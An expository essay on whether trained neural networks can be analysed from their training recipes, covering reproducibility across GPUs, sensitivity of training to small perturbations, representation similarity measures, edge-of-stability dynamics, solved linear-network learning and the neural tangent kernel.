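# Analysing trained neural networks separately from the training algorithms that produce them

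## What a training recipe specifies and what it leaves unexplained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing from one part of the network to the next. A small network has a few thousand weights, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Engineers write a training procedure instead of setting the weights by hand. The procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

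The procedure for training a neural network fits on a few pages that a competent programmer can read. It produces a file of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read in the same way. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about how much a person knows about the trained network by knowing the procedure.

### From random weights to a trained network

Training needs a measure of error. The loss, written $L(\theta)$, is a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

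$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. The initialisation sets the starting point $\theta^{(0)}$, typically by drawing each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

The smallest possible case is a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by $\theta$, and one training example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. With squared error, the loss is $(2\theta - 6)^2$ and its gradient is $8\theta - 24$. If training starts at $\theta = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.05, the first gradient is −16, so the weight moves to 1.8. The next two steps take it to 2.28 and 2.568, and it continues to approach 3.

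Real training works the same way on a far larger scale and with more randomness. Most runs compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The software draws the initial weights and the order of the batches from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one starting number, the seed.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the form of the function before its weights have values. The data are the examples, and the task is the loss that training should reduce. The learning rule is the update equation together with the initialisation and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as $\eta$ that an engineer chooses before training. These four components and the seed make up the training recipe, which specifies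 a single run. Following the recipe takes the weights through a sequence $\theta^{(0)}, \theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(T)}$, called the training trajectory. The trained network is the architecture with its weights fixed at $\theta^{(T)}$.

A network with 25 million 32-bit weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-50, takes up 100 megabytes. Saving the weights after every step of a 500,000-step run would take 50 terabytes. Laboratories therefore usually save only checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from selected steps.

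### Repeating, predicting and explaining

Someone who calls a network "analysable" because its training is fully known might mean that they can repeat the run and get the same weights, or that they can predict the outcome, or some property of it, without doing the run. Or they might mean that they can explain how the finished network gets from input to output.

In the one-weight example, a person has all of these abilities. Anyone can redo the arithmetic. The weight after $t$ steps equals $3 - 2 \times 0.6^t$, so a person can calculate its thousandth value without working through the 999 before it. A complete explanation of the trained network is that it multiplies its input by three.

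In larger systems, someone can know a rule exactly and still be unable to foresee its result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed table determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The table has eight entries, so there are 256 possible rules, all equally short. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 the models soon reached the best possible predictions. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, yet anyone can run all three rules exactly. The experiment measures what models with limited computation can learn, so it does not prove that rule 30 has no shortcut for predicting its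 result, but it does make it hard to argue that a short rule must have a foreseeable result.

Engineers can predict the loss of a large language model without explaining how the model works. They fit a curve to the losses of smaller models, and the curve doesn't show how the large model adds two numbers or recalls a capital city. Researchers could conceivably also explain a network without knowing its training recipe. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal mechanisms of trained networks, often starts from weights whose training data the investigator has never seen.

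Someone with the full recipe can repeat a training run if the hardware allows it. It is much less clear how much they can predict from the recipe, whether being able to repeat or predict a run helps explain the trained network, and how much an investigator can learn from the weights alone.

### The argument from length

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued for studying the recipe in a 2019 paper for neuroscientists, *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Since the code would be the same whatever the pictures showed, most of the information in those weights must come from the data. The visual world is complicated and may have no compact description, in which case a network that has captured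 it has none either. They conclude that researchers who want to understand such networks should study the rules of learning. They conjecture that the same holds for brains, where the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the connections they produce.

A training recipe of 100 lines, with 80 characters per line and 8 bits per character, takes up 64,000 bits. A trained network with 25 million weights, at 32 bits each, takes up 800 million bits, which is 12,500 times as many.

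Both figures are rough. The hundred lines call software libraries that contain much more code, although a reader needs only the idea behind most of it. The weights are also partly redundant. Lindsay's (2020) review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, cites a finding that as many as 95% of a model's weights could be guessed from the remaining 5%. If that proportion held for the network above, 40 million bits would remain, still 625 times the length of the code.

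Lillicrap and Kording compare two board games to show what a compact description would look like. A few instructions are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and so on. The rules of Go are also short, and a short program can train a network to play it well, but no one has produced a comparably short account of how to play it well.

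The weak point here is the inference that something has no compact description because nobody has written one down. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the same inference in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that today's advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model, they argue, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller in the first place. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who remarked in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. This is decent evidence that no paragraph-sized program recognises pedestrians. It is weaker evidence against descriptions of intermediate length, and it concerns what people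 managed to write before they had a working network to take apart.

The claim that the information comes from the data also needs qualifying. Lindsay calls the dataset the "undeniably non-compact component" of deep learning and asks whether every account of vision must include all of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's training images fill more than 100 gigabytes, over a thousand times the 100 megabytes of weights, so the complete recipe for an image classifier is longer than the network it produces. The learning rule is short, but it does not determine the network on its own.

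For Go, by contrast, the complete recipe can be short. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi and colleagues use it to show that the usual measures of information fit this case badly. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits and then halts. The rules of the game, the training algorithm and a seed make a short program that outputs AlphaZero's weights, so by this measure the weights contain very little information. Yet they occupy megabytes and support superhuman play. Finzi and colleagues write that saying AlphaZero has learned next to nothing is "clearly missing the mark". They trace the problem to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computation, for whom having a program is equivalent to having its output. Any real observer has to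 run the program, which takes thousands of hours on specialised chips.

In another of their experiments, a trained model learned a procedure that was written in neither the program that generated its data nor the training code. The program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities and showed the model the table with parts removed. To predict well, the model had to use the parts it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it unfolded. It learned to do both, in that order. The generating program never estimates anything, since it has the whole table.

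### Why regenerating a network does not explain it

Architecture, code, data and seed describe a trained network completely, in the sense that a computer can rebuild it from them. But understanding a network takes more than a short description that regenerates it, so AlphaZero's recipe is not enough to explain AlphaZero.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain the problem with that idea. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand. Both are compressions, but only Kepler's supports predictions of where Venus will be, because it exploits regularities in the planets' motion, while the shorthand exploits regularities in the notation. Any compression relies on some structure, so we should ask which structure a given compression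 relies on.

Extreme brevity can even make a system harder to use. In 1917 the logician Jean Nicod showed that the propositional logic of *Principia Mathematica* can be derived from a single axiom, written with a single connective, ↑, meaning "not both". In this notation, "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" fills a whole line. Queloz and Beckmann capture this trade-off by adding two lengths, $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$, where $L(M)$ is the length of a model $M$ and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the data $D$ once the model is known. Nicod's system makes $L(M)$ tiny but increases $L(D \mid M)$, because each ordinary inference becomes long and awkward. The axiom is still a real insight for a logician who wants to know how little logic can be built from.

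Suppose someone has only the training recipe for an image classifier and wants to know whether the classifier would still recognise a cow if the grass behind it were sand. They must carry out the entire training run and test the resulting network on the altered photograph, and the answer holds only for that photograph. The recipe is a better starting point for questions about how the network came about, such as what would have happened if the training data had included more pictures of cows on beaches. But without a theory that predicts the outcome, answering even those questions requires training again.

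A network's own internal computations are another complete description, at the opposite extreme from the training recipe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that these computations already amount to an explanation of the network's output, which they call the "ur-explanation". It is always available, but for ResNet-50 it runs to about four billion multiplications per image. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than this record and give much more information about the network's behaviour than the recipe does.

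### Explanations that leave things out

One reply to the argument from length is that an explanation can be useful even if it covers only part of a network's behaviour, or covers it approximately. The argument shows, at most, that no short description reproduces everything a trained network does. Someone who suspects that a medical classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of its X-rays needs to understand that one dependence and can ignore most of the classifier's 25 million weights.

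*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds on this reply by proposing lossy compression of the model that keeps only the most important behaviour. What remains should be the core mechanisms. The proposal assumes that the most important behaviour of an intelligent system is understandable to humans, a conjecture of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's known as explanatory optimism. It also assumes that the functions in question are compositionally sparse, meaning that they break down into a manageable number of smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. Both assumptions may well hold for some networks and fail for others, and nobody has shown that they hold for large networks in general.

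Hendrycks and Hiscott object that compression discards the wrong part of a model, because much of its complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases in which a system does harm. How much an explanation can leave out depends on its intended use. The objection is strong against any claim that a simplified account can be used to certify a model as safe. It is much weaker against the X-ray example, where the investigator wants to establish that one dependence exists and doesn't need to rule out all others.

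Lillicrap and Kording concede that compact descriptions of trained networks may yet be found, and Lindsay is more hopeful. When she wrote her review, the main thing known about good sets of weights was that optimisation finds them, but she saw no reason for research to stop there. She pointed to methods that train networks to full performance with only a fraction of the usual weights as a sign that shorter and perhaps more understandable descriptions exist. As Nicod's axiom suggests, a network with fewer weights is not necessarily easier to understand, but it leaves an investigator with less to examine.

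Simon and colleagues agree with Lillicrap and Kording that the training recipe is fully visible. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write. An experimenter can read the equations that drive training and record every weight, gradient and activation (the value that an internal unit takes for a given input). Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. The components of the recipe interact, so the dynamics are nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, and depend subtly on the hyperparameters. Nobody has yet found a simple way to characterise the data.

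Lillicrap and Kording propose studying the learning rule because the networks it produces may be too complicated to describe. Simon and colleagues want to use the rule to calculate properties of those networks. They expect regularities beneath the complexity and call the theory they hope for learning mechanics. It would mainly predict coarse statistics of training and performance, since a fully detailed theory, like a map as large as the world, would be of little use. They also accept that such a theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. If it succeeded, engineers could predict a good deal about an image classifier before training it, but researchers would still have to find out how it recognises a cow.

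## How far the same recipe produces the same network

Repeating a training run often produces different weights. Sometimes people change the seed deliberately, to see how much of the first result was luck. The weights can also differ when people change nothing, because the hardware adds numbers in a different order.

Besides the initial weights and the data order, the seed controls any random alterations to the examples, such as the flips and small shifts that engineers apply to training photographs. It does not control rounding, which can vary with the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding a second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the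 last few.

Networks train mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and then combine the partial results. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two software features that can make results vary. A library may time several algorithms for the same operation and pick the fastest, which can change from run to run. The lanes may also add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Changing the chip adds further differences. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries choose algorithms partly by the chip's design, and the matrix-multiplication circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs round intermediate results differently from one generation to the next, in ways the company does not document.

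### Repeating a run bit for bit

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine. It is reproducible, in the report's sense, if it returns the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode. Reproducibility takes more work, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. The order of the training data can also change with the number of machines that share the work.

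Gensyn's engineers removed these differences one at a time. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip, a method that *Verde* (2025) had already described. Some chips round once when they calculate $a \times b + c$ and others round twice, so the software always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the training data form a single stream however many machines read from it.

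The company used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 GPUs for about a month. It published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can rerun an individual step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. This reproducibility made training slower. The company found that standard PyTorch software processed the same data about five times as fast on the full cluster, and 12.2 times as fast on a single machine with eight GPUs when both programs used 16-bit numbers.

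To reduce the cost of making the run repeatable, Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for much of the model's arithmetic, which changed the network that the run produced. After 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), the loss, measured in nats, differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run on the same data in the same order.

Large laboratories can also make their training repeatable, at least on their own machines. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, is deterministic from end to end.

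### Small changes at the start of training

Training tends to enlarge a difference in the last digit rather than erase it. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

To judge how different two trained networks are, researchers often examine the weights that lie between them. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the network's error at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The two networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays flat along this line, and a rise in error is called a barrier.

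When Frankle and colleagues made the copies at the very start of training, only LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, passed this test. For the larger image classifiers, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later stayed connected, meaning that the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the copies had to be made at least 1.5% of the way through training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, they had to be made at least 16% of the way through for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50.

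Copies made later have fewer training steps left in which to drift apart, and this might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

A curved path of low loss can still connect two networks that have a barrier on the straight line between them. Earlier work that Frankle and colleagues cite found such paths between networks trained from different initial weights.

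In this experiment the copies receive different data at every step after they separate, so it is hard to tell whether they part because of that continual jostling or because training itself magnifies small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the jostling. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and then trained both with the same data in the same order on deterministic settings. Without the change, the two runs ended with exactly identical weights. With it, they measured the barrier

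$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[\, L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta') \,\big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two sets of final weights. It gives the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds what one would expect from the losses at its two ends.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after 125 of the 25,000 training steps (0.5%). Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, still produced a barrier. All the networks reached between 88% and 90% accuracy on test images, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the runs had diverged.

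The single-weight changes were still much larger than a rounding error, but the one-bit result of Summers and Dinneen covers changes that small. Together the two findings suggest that moving a training run to a different GPU can produce a different network, provided the rounding differences enter in the first steps, as they normally would.

Kwok and colleagues could reduce this sensitivity but not remove it. A wider, shallower network helped, as did a longer warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate is still small), but a network with both still diverged when they changed its initial weights. The name "butterfly effect" is a slight exaggeration, because in textbook chaos the distance between two paths grows exponentially, and in these experiments it did not.

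Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, is generally much less sensitive. But more prior training does not always reduce this sensitivity. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT, the checkpoint with the most prior training gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks.

### Different weights, same function

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding, because the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and each additional hidden layer multiplies the count.

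Swapping neurons can create a barrier between two copies of one network. Take a network with two hidden neurons that each keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first neuron multiplies its input by 1 and the second by −1, and the network adds their results, so it computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the network still computes the absolute value. The midpoint between these two sets of weights is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input.

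Some barriers between trained networks might therefore exist only because their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues cite studies that trained networks from different initial weights, reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible, and found that loss then stayed low along a line between them. In their own experiments, where both networks started from almost the same weights, reordering did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the changes at the start probably led to real differences in function. They can't be certain, because nobody can try every ordering, and their search may have missed one that would have lowered the barriers.

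### Agreement in outputs and in representations

Two networks joined by a flat line can still give different answers. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that each pair of copies classified differently. For the full-sized networks, this number was roughly the same whether or not a barrier separated the copies. The weights could also be far apart. When ResNet-20 copies first became connected, the distance between their final weights was still more than half the distance the weights moved during all of training.

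The results were different for pruned networks, from which Frankle and colleagues had removed most of the weights. Pruned ResNet-20 copies with a barrier between them disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. Each copy misclassified about 1,100 images, so they could have disagreed on 2,200 at most. Copies with no barrier between them made fewer errors and disagreed on about 350 images out of a possible 1,700. The improvement in accuracy therefore explains only part of the increase in agreement. Two classifiers can agree on every test image and still have different decision boundaries elsewhere, so comparing their boundaries requires separate tests.

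Comparing representations is harder, because neuron 12 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 12 in another. Researchers usually compare how each network relates the inputs to one another instead. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates how similarly a network represents every pair of inputs and then compares the tables of two networks. Kwok and colleagues found that earlier and larger changes to the weights left larger differences by this measure, and that pairs of networks with no barrier between them still differed somewhat.

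In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one was trained on images and another on text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. As evidence, they ran vision models on pictures and language models on the matching text. The representations in more capable language models appeared more similar to those in the vision models.

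*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from how similarity was measured. With a limited number of inputs, CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, and the score rises with the number of neurons in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600, which makes a high best score more likely by chance. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, so their scores would rise even if their representations were unrelated.

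To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing, so that the text no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. This gave them a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When a study reports the best match over all layers, it has to run the same search on the shuffled versions.

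They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second kind of measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1%, whatever the width of the model. The correction hardly changed this measure, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

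Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to one another but not about how far apart they are. The 0.85 figure measures how closely the overlap in neighbours follows capability, not the share of neighbours the models have in common. Because the models had different architectures and training data, the result shows that some relations between inputs depend surprisingly little on the details of the recipe. It gives no reason to expect two models to have similar weights or circuits.

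The same correction matters less for Kwok and colleagues' experiments. They compared networks of the same width at the same layer, so a baseline that rises with width cannot explain why earlier changes led to larger differences.

### Predicting the path of training

The sensitivity experiments show that two training runs will diverge, but not which path either will take. Theorists have had some success predicting a single run's path from its starting weights.

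The simplest case is a loss shaped like a parabola, $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $c$ is the curvature. The gradient is $cx$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1 - \eta c)x$. The one-weight network described earlier had a curvature of 8 and a learning rate of 0.05, so its error was multiplied by 0.6 at every step, which gives the $0.6^t$ in its formula.

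If the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor falls below −1, and $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and continues to shrink toward zero. A curvature of 25 gives a factor of −1.5, so the same error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude.

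The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is its sharpness, $S$. Training can work even when the sharpness does not stay below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this for full-batch training, in which every step uses all the examples and no randomness enters after the start. In one run, the network was an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew and the loss rose, until the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Researchers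 call this the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues include it among the simple empirical laws they want learning mechanics to build on.

Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises in the first place, but there is a good explanation for why it falls. Suppose the weights have swung a distance $x$ from their average position $\bar{w}$ along the sharpest direction $u$. The gradient at that point is approximately

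$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + x\,S(\bar{w})\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar{w})$$

The middle term changes sign whenever the weights swing to the other side, so it cancels out over time. The last term contains $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides. It points towards greater sharpness. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every swing pushes the sharpness down, and larger swings push it down more.

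Cohen and colleagues averaged over the swings to get an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2(t)\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Without the second term, this is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The second term penalizes curvature, and $\sigma^2(t)$ is the average squared size of the swings. It is zero while the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, and at the threshold it takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further, so it does not have to be fitted to data. A more general version of the equation covers swings in several directions at once.

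In their experiments, the weights stayed close to this path for thousands of steps, while gradient flow drifted away from it. The equation also predicted the average size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve for several architectures. The individual swings remained hard to predict and were often chaotic when there were several sharp directions.

The central flow also clarifies the role of the learning rate, which sets the pace of training and limits how sharp a region the weights can settle in. With a learning rate of 0.01, full-batch training will keep the sharpness at or around 200 if it ever rises that far, whatever the seed.

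Cohen and colleagues derived the equation for the central flow by informal reasoning, so the evidence for it is how well it fits actual training runs. The fit gets worse at high learning rates, and large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. Such spikes seem to be more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models and most classifiers use. The equation does not yet cover the usual training on random batches. Following the central flow takes more computation than the training run it describes, and it has to be repeated for each new seed because it starts from one particular set of initial weights.

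## Theory of how training forms representations

Theorists can solve the equations of training on paper for a few networks simpler than those in the central-flow experiments. The solution gives the network's internal representation at every moment of training, without having to train it.

### Learning one component at a time

The best-known solved case is a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. It multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output, $W_2W_1x$. Since $W_2W_1$ is itself a matrix, a single layer could compute the same function. But the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how this affects learning.

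Their main example has 32 items with 1,000 features each. The features come from a branching tree with five levels, so items on the same branch share many of them. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the relation between items and features into components. Each component links one pattern across the items to one pattern across the features, with a strength $s$. If the items were living things, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

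Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. They also choose small starting weights that give each component its own route through the hidden layer. Each component then depends on only two numbers, the weight $p$ from its input pattern to the hidden layer and the weight $q$ from there to its output pattern. The strength that the network has learned so far is $a = pq$. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent gives

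$$T\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - pq), \qquad T\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - pq)$$

where the time constant $T$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. By the product rule, $a$ changes at the rate $(p^2 + q^2)(s - a)/T$. If $p$ and $q$ start out equal, they stay equal, so $p^2 + q^2 = 2a$ and

$$T\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Biologists use the same equation for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and slow again at the end because $s - a$ is small. Solving the equation gives the time that a component takes to get from a starting strength $a_0$ to a strength $a$:

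$$t = \frac{T}{2s}\,\ln\frac{a\,(s - a_0)}{a_0\,(s - a)}$$

Suppose that two components both start at 0.001, one with a target of 3 and the other with a target of 1. The first reaches half its target after about $1.33\,T$ and the second after about $3.45\,T$. When the stronger component is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 0.014. The stronger one reaches 90% of its target at $1.70\,T$, before the weaker one reaches 10% at $2.35\,T$. The loss therefore drops, stays nearly level for a while and then drops again.

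These stages come from the hidden layer. In a network with a single layer of weights, the equation would be $T\,da/dt = s - a$, and every component that started from zero would reach half its target at the same time, about $0.69\,T$. With two layers, each weight's gradient is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so a component grows in proportion to its current strength, and a stronger target makes it grow faster. Smaller starting weights spread the stages further apart. If both components start at a strength of one millionth, they reach the halfway point at $2.49\,T$ and $6.91\,T$.

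The solution also shows where training ends. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than the task has components, the network learns only the strongest components, one per neuron. Training has other fixed points, but they are all unstable.

The theory leaves one aspect of the representation open. Rotating the hidden layer, and rotating the second layer's weights to match, gives another solution with the same output, so the equations do not determine what any individual neuron responds to. They do determine how similar the hidden representations of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are:

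$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = \sum_k a_k\,(v_k\cdot x)(v_k\cdot x')$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of hidden activations, and $v_k$ is the input pattern of component $k$. Two runs from different seeds can therefore end with different neurons but the same table of similarities. Centred kernel alignment compares tables of this kind.

The derivation assumes white inputs, but photographs are far from white because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. It also assumes that each component of the task has a separate route through the network, and setting up these routes exactly would require decomposing the task before training. With ordinary random initial weights, the components overlap in the hidden layer and compete for it. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights, and found that it approximated the learning curves reasonably well. It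 also came fairly close for a network with a tanh nonlinearity, which squashes each activation to between −1 and 1, though they warn that this probably depends on the task.

Later work has found staged learning beyond the solved case. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen a network's tendency to learn some components before others. They also report that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes an analysis in which deep linear networks reproduced patterns in how children's concepts develop, such as learning broad distinctions before fine ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the method to some networks with nonlinear neurons by treating them as combinations of linear modules.

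### Training that barely moves the weights

A second way to get solvable equations is to keep the nonlinearity and assume that the weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$. Over short distances, the output of any smooth network is nearly a straight-line function of its weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

This approximation is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of the input. It always holds at the beginning of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term "lazy training" for the less obvious case where it still holds at the end.

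Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the equation that governs training in this case. Take the squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $x_i$. Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

The output for any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training data, changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

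$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If $K$ is large for two photographs, correcting the network's answer for one also shifts its answer for the other. If $K$ is zero, the correction doesn't change the other answer.

This equation is exact for any network, but it is hard to use because $K$ changes with the weights. In lazy training $K$ keeps its initial value, so the equation is linear and theorists can solve it completely. The errors split into independent patterns, and each shrinks exponentially at its own fixed rate. The solution also covers inputs outside the training data, so theorists can use it to predict generalisation.

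Jacot and colleagues proved that a network with the usual random initialisation approaches this case as its layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training, does not depend on the seed, and can be calculated from the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Much of what the recipe will produce is therefore known before training starts, and the seed affects only the network's initial function.

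A rough count shows why the representations in a wide network hardly move. Take a network with $n$ hidden neurons and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. The gradient for each hidden weight contains the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each one moves by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in training. The effect of that movement on the output picks up the same factor again, which makes it about $1/n$. But $n$ neurons all push the output in a useful direction, and together they change it by about 1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each activation shifts by roughly a hundredth of its usual size while the output changes by as much as the task requires.

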